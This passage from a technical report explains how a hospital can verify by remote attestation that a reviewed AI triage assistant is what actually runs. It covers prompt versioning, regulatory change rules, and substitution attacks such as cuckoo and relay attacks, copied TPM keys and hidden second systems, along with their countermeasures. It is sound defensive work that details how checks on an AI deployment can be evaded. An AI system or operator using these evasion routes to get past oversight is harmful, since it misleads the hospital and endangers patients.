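The run-time checks are the main addition to ordinary attestation. If an intruder opened a command prompt on the triage server or sent letters to an unknown address, the checks in the last row could detect it within about a minute. While operators are still learning what is normal, an alert lets them record unusual behaviour without stopping the service.

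These checks might miss the edit of 20 March. Starting a debugger would probably cause an alert, but an intruder who exploited a flaw inside the inference program could change the rule without starting another program. Spina and colleagues place such data-only attacks out of scope, and give the example of changing a flag that marks a user as an administrator. This exclusion is more serious for an AI system than for most software, because the system's prompt, rules and weights are all data. The draft provides for hashing prompts and filter rules, but only when a program loads them.

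Spina and colleagues propose storing the weights under authenticated encryption, because hashing more than 100 GB at start-up is slow. Decryption then fails if someone without the key has altered the file. They consider this equivalent to hashing, but it is weaker for the hospital, because a supplier who holds the key can encrypt the 4-bit model and decryption will succeed. Their draft also advises recording a digest of the weights as evidence, which solves this problem if the reviewer supplied the expected digest.

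The kernel checks can also miss changes, because Linux has debugging features that can redirect a kernel function without altering any of the tables covered by the draft's basic checks. Spina and colleagues ask implementers either to list these redirections or to disclose that they don't.

The draft also places the verifier differently from the arrangement at the hospital. It runs inside the protected environment, or right beside it, and sends out only signed verdicts. This keeps private data inside and avoids exporting gigabytes of kernel memory every minute. But the hospital could no longer recheck the evidence, and according to the draft, a misconfigured verifier could sign false passes with full authority. The draft's remedy is to measure the verifier's own policy. For the triage assistant, the reviewer, not the supplier, should write that policy.

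Invary has a commercial interest in the run-time layer because it sells run-time integrity checks. The draft endorses no products, but its most thorough kernel check calls for a specialised service of this kind. Both companies keep the rights to whatever they contributed. Rogers (2026), Invary's chief executive, argues in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* that continuous attestation covers the weeks between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. That claim is too strong given the blind spots the draft lists, but the underlying argument still holds, because a check at start-up gives little evidence about a machine's state weeks later.

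### Approving a change and preventing a return

Suppose the triage server is running version 14 of the prompt and the supplier wants to install version 15. An orderly change has seven steps:

1. The supplier sends the reviewer the new prompt and a new manifest. Comparing the two hash trees confirms that h8 is the only component to have changed.
2. The reviewer reads the new wording, runs the tests, and records the results together with the new S.
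3. The supplier and the reviewer sign the new root. The reviewer also signs a statement with the prompt's hash, purpose, hospital and version number. Both go into the transparency log.
4. The hospital adds the new reference values to its verifier. Both versions are now valid.
5. The supplier installs version 15 and restarts the server, and the verifier confirms the new S.
6. After an overlap of, say, 48 hours, the hospital removes the old reference values.
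7. The hospital raises the minimum version number stored in the server's TPM from 14 to 15.

Without the overlap, the server would fail the check whenever the verifier and the server switched at different times. The overlap also allows a quick return to version 14 if the new prompt causes trouble. A single hospital could manage with an overlap of a few hours, but a supplier that serves 200 hospitals has to wait for the slowest one to switch.

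During the overlap, the verifier should accept only the complete old version of the system or the complete new one. If it instead accepted the old or new hash of each component separately, an update to the prompt, the rules and the tool list would allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and the reviewer has tested only two of them. In an untested combination, the new prompt might rely on a rule that the old rule file lacks.

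The minimum version number matters because the reviewer's signature on version 14 never expires. The TPM can keep a counter in its permanent memory that software can raise but not lower. If someone deletes the counter and creates a new one, the TPM starts it above the highest value that any of its counters has reached, so the version numbers have to continue from there. At start-up the loader compares the prompt's signed version number with the counter and refuses the prompt if its number is lower. The verifier would also reject version 14 after step 6, but only at its next quote, while the loader's check blocks it at start-up even if the network is down. The MITRE draft similarly uses minimum version numbers to reject old firmware.

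The hospital should raise the counter last, because it cannot lower it again. If version 15 later causes problems, the reviewer can sign the old wording again as version 16. Raising the counter should require the hospital's authorisation, because an engineer who set it to a million would lock out every approved prompt.

### A weekly prompt and yearly weights

Suppose the prompt changes every week and the weights once a year. If the hospital pins each prompt, every week it needs a new expected value for PCR 8 and has to reseal the letter-fetching credential. With 48-hour overlaps, two versions are valid on 104 days of the year. If the administrator forgets to reseal the credential one week, the assistant stops working at the restart.

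The alternative is to pin the reviewer's approval key, much as PolicyAuthorize does for register values. The loader can then split its measurements between the two free registers on this server. It records a value in PCR 8 that is calculated like S, but with the hash of the reviewer's public key in place of h8, so the value changes only when one of the other eleven components changes. It then checks the signature and version number and records the hash of the prompt in PCR 14. The credential depends on PCR 8, so it remains usable after the weekly edits, and the verifier uses PCR 14 to identify the prompt.

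| | Pinning each prompt | Pinning the approval key |
|---|---|---|
| New pinned values for PCR 8 each year | 52 | 1 |
| Prompt approvals each year | 52 | 52 |
| What a match in PCR 8 shows | The server loaded this exact prompt | The server loaded a signed prompt that is not below the minimum version |
| Someone reinstalls last week's prompt | Mismatch once the hospital has withdrawn the old value | PCR 8 matches until the hospital raises the counter |
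| Someone steals the approval key | The thief must also get the hospital to change its pins | The thief can approve any prompt |

The table assumes that the other components stay the same all year. For this schedule, it is better to pin the exact weights and use the approval key for the prompt. The verifier can still require this week's hash in PCR 14, so the hospital loses little precision. A stolen key is a more serious risk, so the reviewer should keep the key in a separate hardware device that needs two people to sign.

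The weekly restart also clears any edit that exists only in memory. An edit like the one on 20 March would last at most seven days, rather than until a restart months later, unless the engineer repeated it.

Frequent approval can also let standards slip. If the reviewer accepts any prompt that gets at most one more letter wrong than the previous week's, the assistant could fall from 270 correct letters to 218, or from 90% to 73%, in 52 weeks without failing a review. The reviewer should therefore use the same pass mark for every new prompt. Even then, a prompt that would agree with the specialists on 88% of all letters has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on a random set of 300 by luck. A supplier who can submit many prompts will eventually get a weak one through, so the reviewer has to replace the letters from time to time and count the failed attempts.

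### Which changes need a new review by law

An update that changes the hash may or may not legally require a new review. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices agree on some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device, and the maker can then introduce those changes without a new submission for each one.

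The current guidance, dated 18 August 2025 according to the National Law Review, replaced a version from December 2024. Its recommendations are not binding. It also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

If the triage assistant counted as a medical device in the United States, its plan might allow weekly changes to the prompt's wording. Each version would have to agree with the specialists on at least 270 of 300 letters and mark as urgent every letter that triggers the rule about coughing up blood. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept a plan this broad. The plan could also cover the yearly weight updates if it described how the supplier trains and tests the new weights. A switch to an unrelated model would be harder to describe in advance.

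The *EU AI Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment.

| Change to the triage assistant | Under an FDA plan for tested prompt edits | Under the EU AI Act, if high-risk |
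|---|---|---|
| Weekly prompt that passes the planned tests | No new submission | Not substantial if the initial assessment covered such edits |
| Unplanned correction of a spelling mistake in the rules | Outside the plan, so the FDA's ordinary rules on changes apply | Not substantial unless it affects compliance |
| Deletion of the rule about coughing up blood | Outside the plan | Probably substantial, because the requirements include accuracy |
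| Modification that lets the assistant reject referrals | Outside the plan | Substantial, because the purpose changes |

An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the legal duties of its provider, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). If the hospital's own IT staff deleted the rule, the hospital could have to meet obligations that had belonged to the supplier. The signed manifests and the log would help establish who approved which version.

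The EU rules do not apply yet. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* includes medical devices among those products, so the later date would apply to the triage assistant if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as "substantial", according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

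Until then, the hospital can set its own stricter rule, requiring the reviewer to sign an approval for every changed hash and to state in it whether the change falls within the regulator's plan.

### Responding to a mismatch

When the verifier reports a mismatch, new letters go to a person. At 240 letters a day and two minutes each, this is eight hours of work a day. The hospital needs to arrange staff for this beforehand, or someone will be tempted to override the check.

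The security team should save the quote, the logs and, if possible, a copy of the memory before anyone restarts the server, because a restart clears the registers and the memory. The team then looks for the cause. If the reviewer approved the change but the hospital forgot to add the reference values, adding them is enough. If nobody approved the change, the team must also have a person check the letters that the assistant sorted between the last good quote and the first bad one, which is about ten letters if quotes are hourly.

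After a suspicious change, Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the whole environment, running a complete attestation before trusting the replacement, and not carrying over any access granted to the old one. Restoring the reviewed prompt is not enough, because whoever edited it may also have changed something that nobody measures. On the triage server, following the recommendation means reinstalling the reviewed images and issuing a new credential, since the intruder may have copied the old one.

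The MITRE draft also recommends withdrawing the system's keys as soon as any layer fails, which stops the system from working. The triage assistant can tolerate this because each letter is a separate task and a person can take over at the next one, but a machine in the middle of treating a patient may not be able to.

In his slides for DigiCert, Trzupek makes this argument using the example of an AI diagnostic model in an MRI scanner. Making a model unavailable after tampering is useful in an office but can be dangerous while a patient is inside the machine. He proposes attesting at start-up, when releasing keys, and between procedures. If the model changed during a 40-minute scan, the hospital would learn of it up to 40 minutes later. That delay does little harm if the altered model only labels finished images, because the scan can continue and a radiologist can read the images without the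 labels.

The argument is weaker for software that can injure someone directly. If a radiotherapy machine's dose control had changed, continuing could be worse than stopping. The maker therefore has to define a safe state for each function, and a separate safety system must be able to put the machine in that state without relying on the suspect software.

Trzupek describes older hospital machines that the FDA cleared in a fixed configuration and that staff cannot easily take out of service. For machines with a TPM, he proposes recording the register values once in a known-good state, but a hospital may have no independent evidence that a machine in use for five years is in such a state. For unmodified machines without a TPM, he proposes relying on the existing certificate, which he acknowledges would prove only the state of the files.

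The slides report no trial on a scanner. Their example of a working deployment is a newly created confidential virtual machine, which Trzupek himself calls the easy case. The appendix advertises a kill switch that instantly takes a model offline when the service detects tampering. A hospital that bought the product for a scanner would need to confirm that this switch cannot trigger during a procedure.

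## Substituting the machine, the connection or the hardware key

The triage server can pass every check described so far while another system sorts the letters. Field substitution means replacing a reviewed system, or part of it, at the place where people use it. It succeeds when the hospital wrongly assumes that the quote comes from its own server, that the letters go to the machine that produced the quote, that the registers cover every part that matters, that nobody has copied the signing key, or that no second system exists.

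### The wrong machine

Suppose the supplier keeps a second server in its office that runs the reviewed version and has a genuine TPM. The server at the hospital runs the 4-bit model. When the verifier sends a nonce, the hospital's server forwards it to the office server and returns the quote it gets back. The quote is fresh, its signature is valid and every register matches.

Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, and named it the cuckoo attack. A quote shows that some TPM has recorded the approved state, but the user also has to know that this TPM is in the machine being checked. No message that passes through the suspect software can establish that. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help, because the TPM in the other machine is genuine too.

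Parno therefore looked for a channel to the TPM that the machine's software cannot control. One option is a physical connection, such as a port wired straight to the chip, but this requires new hardware. Another is to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the outside of the machine, so that the user can check the key that the machine presents against it. This needs no new hardware, but it works only if nobody has replaced the label.

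Timing the reply is not a reliable alternative. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites a measurement of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a hardware TPM. A signal in optical fibre travels 500 km and back in about 5 milliseconds, so the verifier would have to notice a delay of about 1%, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

### Enrolling the server's TPM

Enrolment applies Parno's second remedy to a machine that a remote verifier will check for years. The hospital records which TPM belongs to which server, ideally on the day of delivery and before the supplier's engineers have access:

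1. A hospital technician disconnects the network, starts the server from the hospital's own start-up disk, and reads the TPM's public endorsement key and certificate.
2. The technician checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate and records the key's hash next to the server's serial number.
3. The TPM creates an attestation key that cannot leave the chip, and the server sends the public half to the hospital's registrar, the program that keeps these records.
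4. The registrar sends a challenge that only a TPM with both keys can solve.
5. If the answer is correct, the registrar links the attestation key to that server. From then on, the verifier accepts quotes for that server only under that key.

Disconnecting the network in step 1 prevents the server from consulting a TPM elsewhere. Some makers also supply a platform certificate, a signed statement that links the endorsement key to the server's serial number. The technician can use it as an independent check.

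For the challenge in step 4, the registrar picks a secret and a random seed *s*. It encrypts *s* with the public endorsement key, and encrypts the secret with the key

$$k = KDF(s, name_{AK})$$

where *KDF* is a function for deriving keys and $name_{AK}$ is a hash of the attestation key's public description. The TPM recovers *s* with its private endorsement key, takes the name of the attestation key that it actually holds, and derives *k*. If the attestation key is in a different chip, the TPM cannot recover the secret. The description also states whether software may export the key, so the registrar can refuse an exportable one before it sends the challenge.

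*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keylime's registrar checks that a TPM is genuine. The supplier's office server would also pass this check, because its TPM is genuine too, so the hospital has to compare the endorsement key with its own list.

An endorsement key identifies only the TPM chip, which on many servers is on a plug-in module that someone can move to another machine. The hospital should put a seal over the module and inspect the seal after repairs. If the maker replaces the main board, a technician has to enrol the new TPM in person. Otherwise the supplier could report a repair that never happened and have the hospital enrol the office server.

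Enrolment is weaker on a rented cloud machine, where the provider creates the virtual TPM. Using Microsoft Azure as an example, Sardar (2025) asks who owns the seed behind a virtual TPM's endorsement key and who signs that key. If the provider does both, the customer's record of the key depends on the provider's honesty.

### The wrong connection

Enrolment ensures that the right server answers the verifier, but if the supplier's engineers control a gateway in front of that server, they can route the letters to another machine while the enrolled server sits idle and produces valid quotes. The hospital therefore needs evidence about the machine at the other end of the connection that carries the letters.

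Most connections on the internet use Transport Layer Security (TLS). In the handshake that opens a connection, the server presents a certificate for its name and proves that it holds the matching private key. Attested TLS adds evidence about the server's software, which is especially useful when the server runs in a TEE in a distant data centre.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs, RA-TLS from Intel and the IETF draft TLS-a. In both, the server sends attestation evidence in place of its certificate and signs the handshake with a short-lived key. The client learns what software the server runs but no longer checks which server it is. Someone who controls the network can therefore redirect the client to any TEE that runs the same software (a diversion attack). Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, trace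 the problem to the missing certificate and to host names that no measurement covers.

Diversion is dangerous for the hospital even though the letters still reach the reviewed software, because the attacker chooses the destination. Sardar and colleagues warn that an attacker who has compromised one TEE anywhere in the world could use it to break the security of all attested TLS connections. On a compromised machine, correct measurements no longer show what happens to the letters.

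### Relay attacks and the seven bindings

In a relay attack, the client's connection ends at a machine that has no acceptable evidence of its own and passes on evidence from the genuine server. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet studied this attack in a companion paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*. A partly overlapping group, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), summarise the results and the vendors' responses in an Internet-Draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

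The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for a sequence of messages that violates a stated security goal. Their goal was that the evidence must belong to the connection the client is using. They tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake:

- the nonce that the client sends in every TLS handshake;
- a separate attestation nonce from the client;
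- the early exporter, a value that TLS derives at the very start of the handshake;
- the server's public key;
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter;
- the attestation nonce with the server's public key;
- the attestation nonce, the early exporter and the server's public key together.

All seven failed. None of them includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share.

A toy example with small numbers shows why that matters. The two ends of a TLS connection agree on a secret by exchanging public numbers. Suppose both raise 5 to a private power and keep the remainder after division by 23. The client picks 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The client then calculates 19⁶ and the server calculates 8¹⁵, and both get a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 19. (With numbers of realistic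 size, nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret from them.)

Suppose a machine in the middle picks 3 and sends its own public number, 10, to both sides. It then shares the secret 6 with the client and the secret 5 with the server. It can copy a nonce or a public key from one connection to the other, so evidence that covers only those looks right to the client. Evidence that covered a hash of the server's secret would expose the relay, because the client has a different secret.

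The attacker also needs a copy of the genuine server's short-lived private key to complete the client's handshake. The official record for the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, includes this condition in its title and lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

How easily an attacker could get the key is disputed. Sakurai argues that it can leak only through a physical attack on the machine, unless the application or the TEE itself has a fault. But Sardar and colleagues point out that a private key can also leak through poor random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers can recreate the key. They cite a flaw that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though they don't claim that it compromised any attested TLS product.

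Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the research exposed a bad way of binding evidence to a connection and left the hardware's root of trust intact. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the researchers' advice supports this point. They recommend attesting after the handshake, when both ends share a secret, which requires a new protocol but not new processors.

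### How the vendors responded

The researchers first contacted a vendor in October 2025. Their draft records these responses up to September 2026:

| Product or project | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March 2026 and two critical ones in August |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory on relay attacks in July, but the researchers still consider the product vulnerable |
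| A project of the Confidential Computing Consortium | Archived in July |
| Privasys | Published advisories in September and moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Meta's private AI service | No acknowledgement in the draft's timeline, and the researchers still consider the service vulnerable |

SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies Meta's entry as WhatsApp's Private Processing. Before its security audit, the service's attestation reports contained no timestamp or random value from the client. Trail of Bits explains that an attacker who compromised a TEE once could have saved the report and the TLS keys and replayed them indefinitely. Meta's updated specification includes a client nonce along with the server's public key. The nonce stops old reports from being replayed, but the combination of nonce and public key is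 one of the seven bindings that failed against relays.

The makers of Cocos AI replied with a new design. Oina and Miladinovic state in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that it achieves "Level 2" binding and resolves the first advisory. On the researchers' scale, level 2 covers the key that encrypts the handshake, and level 3 covers the key that encrypts the data afterwards, such as the letters. The researchers doubt that attestation during the handshake can reach level 3 on its own. One of the August advisories concerned a simpler fault, in which Cocos AI could accept evidence from AMD machines with the binding field empty or missing. Verifiers therefore need to be tested with that field left out, even when the protocol is well designed.

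### TLSLatch, TEE Anchor and the SEAT working group

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, which keeps the server's ordinary certificate and adds attestation for each connection. The evidence shows that the server's public number for this connection, the 19 in the toy example, came from inside the protected machine. A machine in the middle can copy the 19, but it cannot calculate the secret without the private 15. Client-side software holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. Neither the application nor its TLS library has to change.

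The TLSLatch prototype ran on a confidential virtual machine with a processor from the Chinese maker Hygon, and its clients ran on Linux, Windows and macOS. Requests of 1 KB took 57% to 66% less time than with a nested design that puts one encrypted connection inside another. This comparison doesn't show how much slower TLSLatch is than plain TLS.

Gu and colleagues also work out what an attacker needs in order to read a client's data while the genuine service supplies the answers. Let *T* mean that the attacker can pass the client's check of the server's identity, *R* that the attacker has access to a live TEE that the client would accept, and *B* that the attacker has copied the secret state that the evidence covers. Leaving out some technical conditions, the attack succeeds if

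$$T \land (R \lor B)$$

If a single long-lived key both identifies the server and is the key the attestation evidence covers, an attacker who steals it gains both *T* and *B*. TLSLatch separates these two roles and uses new secret state for every connection, so a stolen certificate key is no longer enough. An attacker who combines *T* and *R*, by holding the certificate key and an accepted TEE whose contents they can read, could still succeed.

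TEE Anchor makes *R* harder to obtain by limiting which machines the client accepts. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's permanent identifier. The verifier first checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. An attacker who has extracted the signing key from a different processor fails this comparison, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that processor's identifier. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. Sakurai also tested it with data from AMD machines and with an emulated Arm system.

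| Alternative | How it identifies the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD issues a signing key tied to a cloud provider | Intended for cloud providers, and only for AMD processors |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs the platform's identifier | Only for Intel processors |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations keep a joint register of processors and their locations | Registration needs costly evidence, such as physical witnesses, and a majority vote |

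These comparisons come from Sakurai, who works for the company that developed TEE Anchor. All the schemes require trust in whoever vouches for the machine. If the supplier signed the certificates, it could sign one for a server in its own office. In a cloud version of the triage assistant, the data centre's operator or the reviewer should therefore sign them. The signer must also revoke a certificate when a machine is sold, because the identifier stays with the processor. The scheme also assumes that the organisation keeps attackers away from its machines, which a certificate cannot show.

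The IETF has formed a working group called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) to standardise attested TLS, according to Calendify's *Confidential Computing*. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating the group, describes it as the first in the IETF's history with formal analysis in its charter. Its participants disagree about whether to attest both during and after the handshake, or only after it. Sardar and colleagues object to doing both because the attestation during the handshake still lacks a shared secret, and would be unnecessary if the later attestation stops relays. The older draft that the researchers had found vulnerable was withdrawn in July 2026.

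The triage hospital doesn't have to wait for a standard, because it controls the referral system and owns the server. It can have the TPM create the private key for an ordinary TLS certificate, with a policy that permits the key's use only while the registers hold their approved values. The TPM can use the enrolled attestation key to sign a statement that the new key is in the same chip and has that policy. The hospital then issues the certificate, and the referral system sends letters only over connections authenticated with it. A machine in the supplier's office cannot complete the TLS handshake on its own. However, someone with full rights on the enrolled server could have the TPM complete the handshake for another machine, or read the letters after they arrive, so the server still has to keep engineers out of accounts with those rights.

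### Storage and components that no register covers

A machine with the right TPM can still contain a replaced part. Replacing a disk does no harm if the new one holds the same files. If it holds different ones, dm-verity, the measured loader and the minimum version number detect changed system images, altered manifest items and outdated prompts. These checks don't cover anything else on the writable partition.

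A disk also has its own processor and firmware. Altered firmware could return the approved bytes when the loader hashes a file and different bytes when the inference program reads it. The measured loader and dm-verity both prevent this because they hash the same bytes that the program receives.

For other parts, the boot registers cover the programs that the main processor runs but often miss the firmware that runs elsewhere:

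| Part | What the boot registers cover | What the hospital needs to add |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | The start-up program that the main processor runs, in PCR 2 | The card's own signed report, checked against a key recorded at enrolment |
| Network card | The same kind of start-up program | Signed firmware, and encryption that ends inside the server |
| Management controller, a small computer for remote maintenance | Usually nothing | Its firmware's measurement if it can report one, and a network that the supplier cannot reach unsupervised |
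| Laboratory database on another machine | Nothing | An attestation of that machine, or checks on the data it returns |

The management controller is the most serious of these on the triage server. It works even while the server is off, and it can typically restart the server, attach a virtual disk and install new firmware. Most of those actions would show up in the registers at the next start, but the registers would not show what software the controller itself is running.

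A list of serial numbers helps to detect a replaced card, but a counterfeit can report the original card's serial number. A card with its own attestation key can give stronger proof of its identity, because a counterfeit has no copy of that key. If a card has no attestation key, someone has to open the case and inspect the card.

The measurement must also identify the part completely. Sardar and colleagues record that Edgeless Systems published a critical advisory for Contrast in August 2026, titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions". Contrast runs packaged applications, called container images, in confidential virtual machines, and its policies are supposed to restrict which images can run. If a policy mistakenly permits a substitute image, checking that the right policy is in force won't reveal the substitution. The hospital should test for this by replacing an image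 and confirming that the server rejects it.

### Physical possession and copied keys

Every quote depends on a private key that should exist in only one chip. If someone extracts the key, any computer can use it to sign false quotes, and the signatures will pass verification. The ACLU points out that, in WhatsApp's Private Processing, one extracted key could let an outside machine convince a user's phone that it was protected hardware.

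Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from current hardware or made it produce false reports:

| Research | Products affected | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail (2020) | A firmware TPM from Intel and a TPM chip from STMicroelectronics | Extracted signing keys | None to the hardware itself |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD TEEs with DDR4 memory | Extracted secrets from protected memory | Physical |
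| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel, AMD and NVIDIA protections, on servers with DDR5 memory | Extracted secrets, including Intel attestation keys | Physical |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Forged reports | Control of the host's firmware |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged reports on TDX, with more limited effects on AMD | Physical |

The equipment for DDRop, the most recent of these attacks, cost less than $200. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to memory encryption that keeps data secret but does not let the processor check whether the data is current. Intel and AMD accept the findings but consider the attack outside their threat models because it requires physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The weakness is in the hardware, so a software update cannot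 simply remove it.

Fabricked, by contrast, needed no physical access. AMD treated it as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A verifier benefits from the updates only if it rejects older firmware, and it shouldn't rely on the version that the firmware itself reports. According to Trail of Bits, WhatsApp's app now reads the version from data signed by AMD, which compromised firmware cannot forge, and rejects any version below a set minimum.

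Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects to the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks because he thinks secure enclaves are meant to protect against someone with physical access. How much the exclusion matters for checking a reviewed AI system depends on who holds the machine. The triage server is in the hospital's locked machine room and the supplier works on it remotely, so the exclusion matters little to the hospital. If the supplier hosted the server, it would have physical access to the machine it was being checked on, and the vendors don't promise protection in that case. A matching quote would then be weak evidence that a determined supplier was running the reviewed version, though checking quotes would still catch accidents and careless changes.

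The vendors' position also distorts comparisons of severity scores. Sardar and colleagues compare their relay attack's score of 7.5 with the scores of other flaws and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But their comparison includes TEE.fail without a score. Nobody issued a CVE for it, so the missing score isn't evidence that the attack is mild.

Enrolment limits the damage from a copied key. If the verifier accepts any genuine processor, an attacker can buy one, take it apart at leisure and use its key against every hospital. With enrolment, the verifier accepts only the enrolled chip and the attacker has to reach it, so the hospital should guard the server from delivery onwards, log who enters the machine room, and withdraw the key when the server leaves for repair or disposal.

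### A second system beside the attested one

Even if all these protections work, the supplier might run a second, unreported system. A quote describes only one machine, so even a thousand correct quotes from the triage server wouldn't show whether the supplier had one server or two. The hospital can't ask an unreported machine for a quote either, because it doesn't know the machine exists.

Controlling what a second system would need is often easier than proving that no second system exists. A second triage system would have no letters to sort if the referral system encrypts every letter so that only the attested server can decrypt it, and the reviewed program never forwards the letters. This works because the hospital controls the input. It fails if the supplier receives the letters first, or if a regulator wants to know whether a company also runs an unreviewed model on its own data.

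Other evidence can then help, although each kind has limits. An inventory compares the machines a company declares with its purchases and electricity use. A server with several graphics cards can draw more than a kilowatt, which is noticeable in a hospital's machine room but not in a large data centre. Seals show whether someone has opened a case, but only if a person checks them and nobody can copy them.

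Unannounced inspections work by chance. If a second system is in the building on a share *f* of days and inspectors come on *k* random days, the chance that at least one visit coincides with it is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k$$

With *f* = 50% and four visits a year, the chance is 94%. The formula assumes that the inspectors recognise the system when they see it and that nobody can remove it while they wait at reception. If the supplier knows the dates, the chance can fall to zero. An inspection also covers only the premises the inspectors may enter, and the second system could be in another country.

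Network records can reveal a distant system if the letters pass through the hospital's network. The hospital should block all outgoing connections from the triage server except those on a short list, and have equipment outside the supplier's control record every attempted connection. Looking for unusual volumes of traffic won't work, because 240 letters a day at 4 KB each add up to less than 1 MB.

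### Recomputing answers on independent hardware

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines several of these measures for a harder case, an AI agreement between rival states. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In this design, devices on the data centre's network cables record hashes of everything that enters or leaves the AI servers, while the operator keeps the underlying data. Later, the inspecting side picks records at random, and the operator must load the corresponding data into an isolated facility, where other computers repeat the work and compare the results. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the facility.

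The hashes commit the operator to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. If it ran a forbidden model, it would have to claim that a permitted one produced the traffic, and recomputing with the permitted model would not match the records. The design repeats security-critical calculations on devices from different supply chains, so neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. It also needs guards, cameras and inspections. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a highly capable adversary in the near future.

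The inspectors don't have to catch every violation. A party that wants to keep its cheating secret is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught exceeds the expected gain. For this to work, both sides need a procedure for handling ordinary faults, because a mismatch caused by a hardware error looks much like one caused by cheating. The paper is a working draft that invites experts to correct it, so it is a proposal rather than evidence that such a system would succeed.

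The hospital could recompute a small sample of the assistant's answers. The referral system saves each letter, the blood tests and guideline passages that the assistant fetched, and the answer. At the end of the month, the reviewer picks some letters at random and sorts them again with the reviewed version on separate hardware. Unlike a rerun of the test set, this uses real letters that the reviewer chooses only after the assistant has answered, so the supplier cannot recognise them in advance.

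The sample size depends on what the assistant has to record. If the supplier secretly sends 2% of letters to a cheaper model that answers 1% of them differently, comparing answers alone would again take about 15,000 letters for a 95% chance of detection. If the assistant also records the probabilities behind each answer, nearly every letter that went to the cheaper model will stand out, and 149 letters are enough. Cankaya suggests using hashes of the model's intermediate calculations as similar extra evidence. As with reruns of the test set, decoding has to be repeatable.

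Recomputation covers only recorded work. A second system with its own cable, inputs and users leaves no record to check, so Cankaya's design also needs control over the building and an account of the computing resources in it.

### Which substitutions a quote reveals

| Substitution | Does a quote reveal it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Another machine answers the verifier | Only if the verifier accepts no key except the enrolled one | Enrolment in person, and again after a repair |
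| The letters go to another machine | No | A TLS key that works only on the enrolled server in its approved state, or evidence that covers the connection's shared secret |
| The connection goes to a compromised machine with the same software | No | A check of the server's identity, and a certificate for its processor from whoever guards it |
| A disk with altered files | Yes, if a measurement covers those files | dm-verity or the measured loader, and a minimum version number |
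| A replaced graphics card or altered management controller | Usually not | The part's own signed report, or an inspection inside the case |
| A copied signing key | No | Guarded hardware, an enrolled key, a minimum firmware version and prompt revocation |
| A second, unreported system | No | Control over who receives the inputs, inventories, network records, unannounced inspection and recomputation |

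## What deployed AI services let outsiders verify

The triage hospital owns its server, so it can choose the registers and run its own verifier. Customers of a commercial AI service get only the evidence that the provider makes available, and one provider may mean much more by "attested" than another. Five questions bring out the differences:

- Which components does the provider measure?
- Are the weights, prompts and rules among them?
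- Who publishes the reference values?
- Can an outsider rebuild the measured image and get the same hash?
- Does the check run on the customer's side?

### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Cohere runs its language models for business customers in confidential virtual machines with protected GPUs. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the measurements cover the firmware, the kernel, the inference program, the policy that determines which packaged programs may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver.

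On AMD machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, the customer's check pins five registers of a virtual TPM, which Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists:

| PCR | Contents |
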